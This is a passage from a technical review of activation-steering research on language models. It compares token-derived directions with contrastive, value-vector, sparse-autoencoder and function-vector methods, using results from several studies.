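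So the contrastive vector does more than reproduce the effect of adding a word to the prompt, but it may still only bias the model toward certain output words. When Turner and colleagues averaged the change in each token's probability over 500 documents, the tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings, while those that lost most had no obvious theme. Adding a fixed bonus to the scores of wedding-related tokens would produce the same pattern.

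### Replacing one word with another

A fairer comparison needs vectors of equal length and a score, and *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) provides both. The goal is to make a model write one word instead of a related one, such as "bank" for "treasury" or "clinic" for "hospital".

The contrastive direction comes from pairs of prompts that ask the model to guess a word from a list of clues. One prompt gives "money, finance, teller, account", which suggests "bank", and its partner gives "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggests "treasury". Neither list contains the answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and about 130 pass a series of filters. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token of the two prompts.

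For the token-based baseline, Wang and colleagues subtract the input embedding of "treasury" from that of "bank" and scale the result to the length of the contrastive vector. They apply both vectors at the same layer and strength (layer 11 and α = 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B). These settings suited the contrastive vector, but they report that they also tried to tune the baseline separately and found no setting at which it worked well.

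The test consists of unfinished sentences for 15 target words. Some lead to the target, such as one about depositing a paycheck. Others lead to the source word, and the rest to something unrelated. GPT-4o compares each steered continuation with the unsteered one and scores the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. The researchers instructed it not to reward a continuation merely for mentioning the target word once. When they reduced the scores to success or failure, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters on 87 per cent of 200 items. The table gives the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B and the rise in perplexity that each vector caused.

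| Sentence leads to | Score, contrastive | Score, embedding | Perplexity rise, contrastive | Perplexity rise, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Source word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| Unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The contrastive vector scored about three times as high as the unembedding direction wherever steering was supposed to work, and it raised perplexity only about a tenth as much. Results on Qwen-2.5-7B were similar, with the contrastive vector scoring 1.13 on sentences that lead to the target. But the row for the source word is the best test of replacement, and the contrastive vector scored only 0.66 out of 2 there.

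The sample outputs show how the embedding difference fails. After "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model continued with "treasury for safekeeping". The embedding difference produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", and the contrastive vector produced "bank for safekeeping". This is an unusually pure case of token inflation, because the embedding difference produced the word "bank" with the wrong meaning and the rest of the sentence followed that meaning. In the "airport" example, the embedding difference didn't even produce the word, and the travellers still rushed into a train station.

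This result doesn't count against unembedding directions. Unlike GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B have separate input embedding and unembedding matrices, so an input embedding in these models is not a row of W_U, and adding it need not raise the probability of its own word through the direct path. Wang and colleagues show that input embeddings make poor steering vectors at layer 11, but their experiment doesn't show whether a row difference from W_U would do better or worse.

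The results also don't show that the contrastive vector shifts a concept instead of a word. In all five contrastive samples shown beside the baseline, the continuation starts with the target word, and the rest follows naturally from it. Once a model has written "airport", it will continue with "catch their flight" without further steering. One of the five, "she felt sudden public guilt over what she had done", fits badly with the opening, where a crowd has just laughed at her.

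The contrastive vector could also encode the output word. Leaving the answer out of the clues doesn't prevent this, because the model is about to write its guess at the end of the clue list. The difference in activations may well include activity that makes the model more likely to write "bank" than "treasury".

Wang and colleagues take the vector's low score on unrelated sentences as a sign that it acts only near the target concept. A fixed bonus on one token's logit would look equally selective. The bonus on "To", for example, mattered mainly at the start of an answer. Similarly, adding 3 to the logit of "bank" raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.69 in a sentence about paychecks, but only from one in 100,000 to about one in 5,000 where the word is out of place.

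Averaging the vectors for five source words into a single vector for each target raised the score on source-word sentences to 0.79. The averaged vector scored 0.59 on sentences that lead to related words not used to build it. The corresponding embedding average scored 0.23 and 0.16. This is some evidence of generality, but the target word is the same throughout, so a vector that simply favoured that word, such as "bank", would also generalize this way.

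The contrastive vector's advantage also depends on carefully selected examples. One filter discards clue lists that a simple classifier can't tell apart using the model's activations. Without this filter, the score on target-word sentences fell from 1.28 to 0.84, and the rise in perplexity grew from 0.19 to 0.34. The embedding difference needs no examples, so the comparison partly measures the value of the 500 pairs of lists and the filtering.

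### Editing the output scores directly

Bhalla and colleagues do work through W_U, and they reach the opposite ranking. With the full pseudo-inverse, their edit for a rise of δ in token *i*'s logit adds this vector to the activation:

$$\Delta h = \delta\,(W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} w_i$$

This is close to Park and colleagues' correction, because $W_U^\top W_U$ is the covariance matrix of the rows, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the mean row. For the direct path, the edit is also the least-squares solution for raising this token's score by δ and leaving all the others unchanged. The researchers use a low-rank version of the pseudo-inverse, which discards some directions, so the formula describes their edits only approximately.

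The formula also explains why some of the settings are so large. The experiments set the chosen logit to as much as 230 times the largest one in Gemma2-2b, 130 times in GPT-2 small and 19 times in Llama2-7b. No vector of 2,304 numbers can change one of Gemma's 256,000 logits and leave the rest alone, so the actual rise is only a fraction of the intended rise. Averaged over the vocabulary, this fraction is the number of dimensions in the residual stream divided by the number of tokens, or about 1/111 for Gemma2-2b, 1/65 for GPT-2 small and 1/8 for Llama2-7b. After this shrinkage, the strongest edits in all three models amount to between 2 and 2.5 times the largest logit, which is enough to put a typical token well ahead of every other token in the logit lens.

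Bhalla and colleagues compare this edit with several alternatives. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for depth to the logit lens, whereas J-lens vectors correct for depth with an average Jacobian. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which people or models then label. The researchers compute the contrastive directions from 200 pairs of sentences per set-up, averaging activations over all tokens, and train linear probes for the topics on the same pairs. Finally, they simply prompt the model to talk about the topic.

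The ten topics are words or names such as "coffee", "yoga", "chess" and "San Francisco". For each topic, the model continues open-ended prompts from a set of 210, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Each continuation is 30 tokens long and counts as a success if it contains the word or phrase.

The two lenses generally had the highest success rate for a given size of edit, except in Gemma2-2b, where a dictionary of directions trained with steering in mind did better. Probes, sparse autoencoders and contrastive directions needed considerably larger edits. The lenses also had the best trade-off between success and coherence, reaching success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while the text stayed within one point of its normal coherence grade. Prompting did better than all of these methods in the models that could follow a prompt.

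A success rate of this kind depends only on whether the text contains the chosen word. A paragraph about tax law passes if it mentions "yoga" once, and a paragraph about stretching, breathing and a rolled-up mat fails if it never uses the word. The lens edit targets that word, while the contrastive direction targets whatever distinguishes two sets of sentences. The result therefore measures which method is better at getting a chosen word into a text. The coherence grade helps somewhat, since it includes relevance to the prompt and agrees well with human ratings, but it doesn't measure how much of the text is about yoga.

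Counting the word "yoga" does not measure whether the rest of an answer fits the topic. In one published sample, Gemma2-2b was steered with the contrastive yoga vector and asked about a favourite scientist. Its answer named Deepak Chopra and then claimed seven years of yoga practice. The choice of Chopra fits the topic and comes before the word "yoga", although one sample proves little. The count would have been the same if the answer had named Einstein and then mentioned a yoga class.

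The lens edits gave the most coherent text when the methods were compared at the same success rate, but less coherent text than the other methods at the same edit size. Even the smallest lens edits lowered coherence considerably. Both findings are consistent with lens edits having a strong effect on the output for their size, so that a small edit is enough to insert the word and a slightly larger one makes the sentence incoherent.

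For Gemma2-2b, the size of the edit is a doubtful measure. Converting an activation to logits and back without editing anything moved it by 0.52 of its own length. The lens edits that produced readable text about yoga had a size of about 0.6, so the conversion accounted for much of that distance. In Llama2-7b, the same conversion recovered the activation almost exactly.

At the highest strengths every method produced repetition, and the repeated text gives a hint about each vector. Under the lens edits for yoga, the model repeated "Yoga" endlessly. Under the contrastive vector for yoga it repeated "initially", and under the one for coffee it produced a run of formatting tags. Under the contrastive vector for San Francisco, the output did end in "Francisco Francisco Francisco". If these strengths were high enough for the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, the repeated tokens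 are roughly the ones the vector favours. That would support the suspicion of Bhalla and colleagues that their contrastive vectors had picked up accidental features of the sentence pairs. Some of the contrastive direction's poor results would then be due to the examples rather than the method. *AutoLexSteer*, by contrast, used heavily filtered examples.

The success of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. The main experiments edited layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 small, layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2b and layer 18 of 32 in Llama2-7b, so two of the three edits came roughly three quarters of the way through the model. When the researchers repeated the test at every layer of GPT-2 small with α fixed, the lenses became much more successful in the later layers, while contrastive directions improved only modestly. We would expect this if lens edits work mostly through the direct path. The evidence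 is a little less clear because the size of the edits varied even though α was fixed. With a much larger α, success approached 100 per cent at all layers for both kinds of method.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried three broader concepts in Gemma2-2b and Llama3-8b: religious language, gendered language and a switch into French. They chose ten tokens for each of the first two, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy" for religion, but could not run the logit-lens edit for French. They scored the first two with keyword detectors, so the objection about mere mention applies here too. No steering method did consistently well, and prompting generally did better, but the lens edits were often the best at working the concept into a sensible answer. One continuation moved from photographing nature to "God's beautiful creation" and then to being a fan of Jesus. A word that the model writes early can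 evidently influence the whole passage, as the opening word "To" did for Sinii and colleagues.

Despite the scores, the researchers don't recommend lens edits for steering in real applications. They consider the available features too rudimentary and think contrastive vectors and prompting are more promising. The larger AxBench benchmark (Wu and Arora, 2025) can't show whether lens edits or contrastive vectors steer better, because it includes no lens-based method. It compares contrastive mean differences with prompting, sparse autoencoders and several kinds of training.

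### Preferences between answer letters

Only the smallest of the four studies uses rows of W_U unmodified. This University of Michigan course report on Gemma-2-2b compares the mean of the rows for a list of positive words with a probe, a second probe trained to be perpendicular to those rows, and contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. The contrastive direction shifted the model's preference most. The mean of the rows matched or beat the probes, and the perpendicular probe still worked. The report is unreviewed and tests only one concept, on a small dataset built from templates, and the score depends on which answer letter the model prefers.

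The row mean matched the probes, but this is only weak evidence that it steers well. Probes are built to measure a concept, and in the theory of Park and colleagues, the direction that best measures a concept is generally not the one that best changes it.

The perpendicular probe is at right angles to the rows for the listed words, so it can't raise their logits through the direct path at any strength. Because it still shifted the model's preference, the shift doesn't require a direct boost to those words. However, the model was choosing between letters, and the probe was not necessarily perpendicular to the rows for the letters, so it could have directly boosted one letter over another. Later layers could also have turned the probe into a boost for positive words, including those on the list.

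Whether a steering vector can raise the score just by directly favouring one answer letter depends on the design of the questions. Ignoring normalization, a vector's direct effect on the gap between the A and B logits is the same for every prompt. If it favours A by 1, it adds 1 to the score on questions where A is the positive answer and subtracts 1 where B is. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the direct effect cancels in the average, and any remaining effect must come from layers that have taken the question into account. A balanced letter test is therefore better than a word count at ruling out token inflation. Only if the questions are balanced would a positive result for a mean of the unembedding rows for several words be evidence that later layers use a token direction as more than a bonus for those words.

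The score has other weaknesses that balancing doesn't fix. The two letters can lose most of their probability to other tokens without lowering the score, like "King" and "king" in the objection of Park, Nief and colleagues. Suppose a model gives the desired letter a probability of 0.6, the other letter 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and steering changes these to 0.03, 0.003 and 0.967. The logit difference has risen from 0.7 to 2.3, but the model has almost stopped answering the question. A vector may also raise the difference from −6 to −3 on every question. The average shift would then suggest a large effect, even though none of the model's answers had changed.

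A model that prefers the cheerful option in a forced choice may not write cheerfully in open-ended text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should test steering in contexts close to its intended use, account for the likelihoods of the model's outputs and compare against baselines. When they applied these standards to two existing methods, they found some interventions less effective than earlier reports had suggested. The Michigan ranking measures a preference at only one token position, so it doesn't show which of the four directions would produce the best text or which would damage it most.

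### What the four designs leave untested

The missing experiment would compare a mean of W_U rows with a contrastive direction for the same concept, adding each at the same layer and positions and with the same vector length. It would then grade free text for the behaviour as well as for the words. Turner and colleagues did not match the vector lengths or grade the text, Wang and colleagues used the wrong matrix for this comparison, and Bhalla and colleagues graded coherence but not behaviour.

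The largest gap is in behaviours without an obvious vocabulary. Wang and colleagues also steer refusal and sycophancy, but in those experiments they drop the embedding baseline and compare two contrastive methods with each other. The results don't show whether steering with a list of tokens could make a model less sycophantic, rather than just more likely to say "honest".

The direct path needs a control too. A researcher could multiply any of these vectors by W_U, add the resulting bonuses to the unsteered model's logits at every step, and let the model generate text. Ignoring normalization, this would reproduce only the direct path. If the text matched the steered text, the vector would be a word bias, however it was obtained. If the contrastive direction steered better than its own logit bonuses and the token direction did not, that would be good evidence that the two differ in kind. The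 perpendicular probe is a partial control, but it removes only the listed words from the direct path, so the vector can still favour other tokens through it.

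## Steering with model components chosen for their readable tokens

Other vectors in a model besides the rows of W_U also stand for recognizable words. To find them, an experimenter can apply the logit lens to any vector of the right length, including the model's own weights, and keep those whose top tokens form a coherent list, such as "safe", "safer" and "safety". The model already adds such vectors to the residual stream during normal use, so there is more reason to expect later layers to respond to them than to a row of W_U.

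### Value vectors in the feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer consists of several thousand units, 4,096 per layer in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. Each unit has two fixed vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer takes the dot product of its input with the key and passes the result through a function *f* that keeps positive numbers and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. This gives the weight $m_i$ with which the layer adds the value vector to the residual stream:

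$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot h)$$

Each value vector is fixed and only its weight depends on the text, so it is in effect a steering vector whose strength the model resets at every position. Multiplying $W_U$ by $v_i$ gives each token a fixed score, $w_t \cdot v_i$. These scores predict side effects on other words, just as they do for a token direction.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 randomly sampled value vectors from the 12-layer GPT-2. The students matched 37 per cent of the tokens to some pattern, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. Some lists are very clear, such as one with "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but most tokens fitted no pattern, so value vectors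 chosen for steering because they are cleanly readable are not a representative sample.

### Promoting safe words in GPT-2

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Geva and colleagues searched the value vectors' top tokens for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten vectors by hand, which took under five minutes. One promoted "thank" and "apologies", and another promoted "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". All ten came from the upper half of the 24-layer model. They then fixed each vector's weight at 3, a relatively high value, for every input. For a vector $v_i$ with original weight $m_i$, this adds $(3 - m_i)v_i$ to the residual stream. Because a typical unit's weight is usually close to zero, the intervention is nearly the same as adding ten steering vectors at strength 3.

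They tested the model on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic continuations and graded the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

Some of the rise in perplexity had little to do with the choice of words, and may have come from forcing ten units to stay on, whatever they promote. In another run, Geva and colleagues picked ten vectors at random from those whose top tokens Perspective rated as harmless. Toxicity fell only to 52.7 per cent, but perplexity still rose to 23.8, more than half the increase caused by the hand-picked vectors.

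The hand-picked vectors also did better than a ban on a list of offensive words, which left 46.9 per cent of continuations toxic. Token inflation can explain this without any wider change in behaviour. A ban leaves the model free to be abusive in words that aren't on the list, whereas raising "thank" and "peaceful" takes probability from every abusive word at once. The remaining baseline, self-debiasing, supports this explanation. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without an added text that encourages toxicity, and lowers the probabilities of words that the text made likelier. This contrastive method acts only on output probabilities, and it brought toxicity down to 37.2 per cent at a perplexity of 23.9. Adjusting word probabilities alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the hand-picked vectors' reduction in toxicity, with a smaller rise in perplexity.

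### Subtracting toxicity instead

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared value vectors in GPT-2 medium with a direction learned from the model's activations. They trained a probe to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, using more than 500,000 labelled examples and the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment. Like a mean difference, the probe comes from contrasting texts. They used it to choose the 128 value vectors closest to it in direction, then read those vectors' top tokens as a check. The tokens included insults, obscenities and sexual terms.

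During generation, they subtracted one vector at the last layer, scaled so that perplexity roughly matched that of a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The F1 column in the table measures how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real continuations.

| Intervention | Toxicity score | Perplexity | F1 |
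|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Subtract the main direction of the 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| Fine-tune with DPO, no vector | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

At nearly equal perplexity, the probe lowered the toxicity score by 46 per cent and the single value vector by 33 per cent. The difference may arise because no single value vector covers everything the probe learned. The one in the table promotes obscenities and words like "garbage", while others promote "delusional" and "arrogant" or "losers" and "filthy". Lee and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to find the main direction of all 128 value vectors, and steering with it closed most of the gap.

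The comparison can't show that either kind of vector changes more than words, because subtracting a vector after the last layer only puts fixed penalties on tokens. The probe's top tokens were obscenities too. But changing words can do much to reduce toxicity. After "You are such a piece of", the unsteered model continued with an obscenity and then repeated the insult. Subtracting the value vector changed the next word to "work", which made the sentence harmless, and the model went on to talk about having worked on something for a while.

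Lee and colleagues also took the DPO-trained model and multiplied the keys of seven toxic units by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 back up to 0.458, while perplexity barely changed, from 23.34 to 23.30. A longer key increases a unit's weight mainly in contexts that already activate the unit, so it has little effect on ordinary text. A steering vector is added or subtracted at every position regardless of context, which probably explains why the subtractions did raise perplexity.

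### The same methods in newer models

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, since both rely on GPT-2, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found different results in newer models. The earlier paper by Lee, who also co-authored this one, had explained DPO's effect largely by a drop in the activity of toxic value vectors. Yang and colleagues tested this by setting only those units to their activity levels after DPO. In GPT-2 medium, 59 units had toxic words among their top ten tokens, and changing them reproduced 20 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B had 7 such units, Gemma-2-2B had 3 and Mistral-7B had 14, and changing them reproduced 2 per cent or less of the reduction in each model.

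These results show that units with readable toxic words account for little of DPO's effect, and that newer models have few such units. The change in activity was small, so we can't infer from it how well a strong subtraction of the same vectors would steer a model.

Subtracting a probe also raised perplexity much more in some other models than in GPT-2 medium. The rise was about 12 per cent in GPT-2 medium, but perplexity more than doubled in Llama and Gemma. These figures are converted from the logarithms that Yang and colleagues report, which make the increases look smaller. The probe lowered toxicity by only about a third in Llama and Mistral.

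They also compared the two kinds of direction more directly, using a vector to choose which feed-forward units to adjust rather than adding it to the residual stream. They took the 55 per cent of units most aligned with the toxic direction, positively or negatively. They reduced the contribution of units whose value vectors help to write that direction by 1 per cent, and increased the contribution of units that write against it by 1 per cent. One version took the direction from the probe. The other subtracted the mean token embedding of five harmless words ("hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome") from that of five obscenities. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, which use the same matrix for input and output, this second vector is a token direction.

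| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Probe subtracted from the stream | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Units adjusted using the probe | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
| Units adjusted using ten words | 0.282 | 0.318 | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The probe-based version worked better in all four models, but the version based on ten words did surprisingly well. When the word-based version adjusted 60 per cent of the units instead of 55, it matched the probe's 0.216 in Gemma and came within 0.04 of the probe's score in the other three models. At the 55 per cent setting, both versions lowered F1 by roughly 5 to 14 per cent, and the word-based version also raised perplexity by about a third in Llama.

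So a direction built from words can identify useful components throughout a model, even if adding that direction to a middle layer might do little. This is encouraging for token directions, but obscenity is close to the most favourable case, because toxic text has a distinctive vocabulary and automated toxicity scores depend heavily on it.

### Sparse-autoencoder features that raise their own words

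Bhalla and colleagues also steered with features, the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, then steer with it in the hope that the label also describes its effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes checking the effect first.

They apply the logit lens to each feature and keep its top 20 tokens. The feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly which also appear among these 20. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest, with probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, and compute

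$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The rank hardly matters in practice. A token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank lower than about 100th, and with Gemma's 256,000 tokens the factor in brackets is then above 0.999. The output score is therefore almost exactly the probability of one of the feature's own tokens under strong steering, which makes it a direct measure of token inflation.

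A feature with readable top tokens may still steer poorly, as two features in Gemma-2-2B show. The top tokens of one feature in layer 8 are all forms of "primary", and those of one in layer 22 are all forms of "hair". Both lists are clear, but the features' output scores are 0.000005 and 0.81, respectively. Steering with the "hair" feature produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Steering with the "primary" feature had no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". This high-strength effect resembles the token injection that Turner and colleagues were looking for.

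Arad and colleagues measured 100 features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features in between scored low on both. When the researchers kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, steered text contained about twice as many of the features' top tokens as before filtering. This result is close to circular, because the output score selects features that raise those same tokens.

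Their test on AxBench, Wu and Arora's benchmark, is more informative. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, fluency, and relevance to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. The concepts come with verbal descriptions, so repeating a token isn't enough. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
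|---|---|---|
| All sparse-autoencoder features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Contrastive mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering direction trained on labelled data | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's headline two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published scores for these features, which were lower than those from the researchers' own unfiltered run. Compared with that run, the gain is 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The filtered features score well above contrastive directions and are competitive with ReFT-r1, but Arad and colleagues copied the last four rows from AxBench without rerunning them. Those methods were tested on every concept, including the ones the filter removed. If the remaining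 concepts are easier to express, contrastive directions might do better on them too.

The original benchmark may also have made these features look weaker than they are, because it used the same steering strength α for all of them. Arad and colleagues tuned the strength for each feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does the same and argues that sparse autoencoders can then beat simple baselines.

Later results for the output score are mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next tokens worked better than the output score in all three models tested. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared filters on 500 AxBench concepts in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, averaging performance over different numbers of retained features. Their filter uses a language model to judge each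 feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it promotes. On this average, it did 23 per cent better than no filter and 31 per cent better than the output score, which means the output score did slightly worse than no filter.

One possible reason is that the output score measures whether a feature raises its own top tokens, regardless of the desired concept. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features for which they had good descriptions of both the activating texts and the promoted words, and found that the two had different meanings for 71 per cent of the features. For example, a feature that responds to "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", and one that responds to currencies promotes "Somalia" and "Mexican". The currency feature could have a perfect output score and still be useless for making a model talk about money.

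### Behaviours without characteristic words

Both the hand-picked value vectors and the filtered features had to pass a test based on words, so they unsurprisingly act on words. The test doesn't measure how common such vectors are among all the vectors that steer.

Suppose a feature in a middle layer makes a model more likely to endorse whatever its user proposes. The wording of the endorsement depends on the proposal, and the prompt "In my experience," contains nothing to endorse. The feature's 20 top tokens might look like noise, and steering with the feature would not need to make any of them more likely. Its output score would be close to zero, and the filter would discard it even if it worked well on real requests. Features in middle layers score low on both measures, and most experimenters add contrastive directions in those layers.

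Choosing features by what activates them is also unreliable. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. Testing each feature's effect on the behaviour directly takes more work, but it doesn't favour concepts that have their own vocabulary. Readable tokens and effective steering also don't always go together when researchers train vectors for a task and read their tokens only afterwards. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), high-layer vectors had the clearest word associations but steered less well than lower-layer vectors with diffuse ones.

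## How much of an activation-derived direction its tokens account for

Readable tokens and good steering don't always go together, so researchers have tested how much of an activation-derived vector's effect its tokens explain. One method is to decode the vector into words, build a new vector from those words alone and check whether it still works. The rebuilt vectors mostly fail, which suggests that the tokens explain little. Another method is to split the vector into a sum of token directions and a remainder, and to steer with each separately. In these tests, however, a small part made of token directions produces most of the effect.

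### Rebuilding a task vector from its words

If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small" and then gives a new word, a language model usually writes the opposite of that word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) find in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, carry information about this task from the examples to the new word.

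To identify these heads, they record each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then run the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they keep the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of these heads' average outputs on correct examples:

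$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

A function vector is not a contrastive direction. The shuffled prompts help to choose the heads, but nobody subtracts their activations from anything.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 5.5 per cent accuracy on six tasks. Adding the function vector about a third of the way through the model's layers raised this to 57.5 per cent. Both figures cover only words that the model gets right when the prompt includes ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed sentences about what a word "usually means" with the word's opposite in 68 per cent of cases, up from 0.3 per cent without it.

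Function vectors had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers. This is good evidence that the vectors don't simply bias the model toward certain words, because such a bias would work about as well near the top of the model. Their effect evidently depends on how later layers process them.

Even so, most of the six vectors decode to sensible words under the logit lens. To test whether these words are enough, Todd and colleagues keep the *k* likeliest tokens in the decoded distribution, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and call the result $Q_k$. They then search for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

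$$\hat{v}_k = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k,\, D(v)\big)$$

*D* is the logit lens followed by softmax, and the cross-entropy CE is smallest when the two distributions match. The search takes only the token probabilities from the original vector. The table gives the accuracy of each version in per cent.

| Task | Leading tokens | Original | Rebuilt from 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
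| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalize a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | fragments and symbols | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

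With 100 tokens, four of the six rebuilt vectors did no better than GPT-J's average without any vector. The capital cities vector kept 70 per cent of the original accuracy, and the plurals vector kept half.

Token inflation could explain the success with capitals. A prompt that mentions the Netherlands already makes "Amsterdam" more likely than "Bangkok", so boosting all capital cities may be enough to make the right one the most likely, even if no part of the vector represents the instruction to look up a capital. The same mechanism can't work for antonyms, because "lesser" and "counterpart" are related to the idea of an opposite but are not the opposite of "hot".

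GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens, far more than there are numbers in the vector, so an exact match on every token would normally determine the vector except for its length and mean, which the normalization removes. Any accuracy lost in the last column must therefore come from an inexact match or an unsuitable length, and doesn't show that the original contained something tokens can't express. The results are also noisy. For capitals, the vector rebuilt from all tokens did worse than the one rebuilt from 100, with standard deviations of 15 and 19 points.

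The translation vector's top tokens are nonsense, and a vector rebuilt from the top 100 is useless, but one rebuilt to match the scores of the whole vocabulary restores nearly all of the accuracy. The information about the task must lie in small differences between the scores of thousands of tokens, which a list of the top tokens doesn't show.

### Steering where the lens can't find the answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, asks whether steering can produce answers that the logit lens can't find in the unsteered model. Nadaf also calls the steering vectors function vectors, but they are contrastive directions. Each is the average residual stream at the last token of 15 prompts with examples, minus the same average for 15 prompts without examples.

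The study covers twelve tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, the colours of objects, the first letter of a word and spelling a word backwards. Each task has eight differently worded prompt templates. The study uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model.

Steering counts as successful if average accuracy at the best layer and strength exceeds 10 per cent. The lens counts as successful if, at its best layer, it ranks the correct token in the top ten for more than 10 per cent of unsteered prompts.

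| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find many cases where the answer was readable with the lens but steering failed, but found only three, all in Mistral: reversing a word in the base model, and reversing a sentence's sentiment in both versions. The paper's title refers to the ten opposite cases, where steering worked but the answer was not readable. These involve capitals, first letters, colours, synonyms and naming the category a thing belongs to. By far the most common outcome was that both steering and the lens succeeded.

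Some of the ten gaps are very large. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88 per cent accuracy, while logit-lens accuracy peaked at 5.6 per cent. But the lens peak came at layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens essentially gives the model's own prediction. Taken literally, it means that Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever had the right word among its ten most likely when given prompts such as "The capital of France is". Lens accuracy for this task also stayed below 8 per cent after steering, although steering worked.

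Different scoring probably accounts for part of this. A steered answer passes if it appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens has to rank the answer's first token highly at one position. A continuation such as "the city of Paris" would therefore pass the steering test but not the lens test. This makes the ten cases weaker evidence of hidden answers than the size of the gaps suggests.

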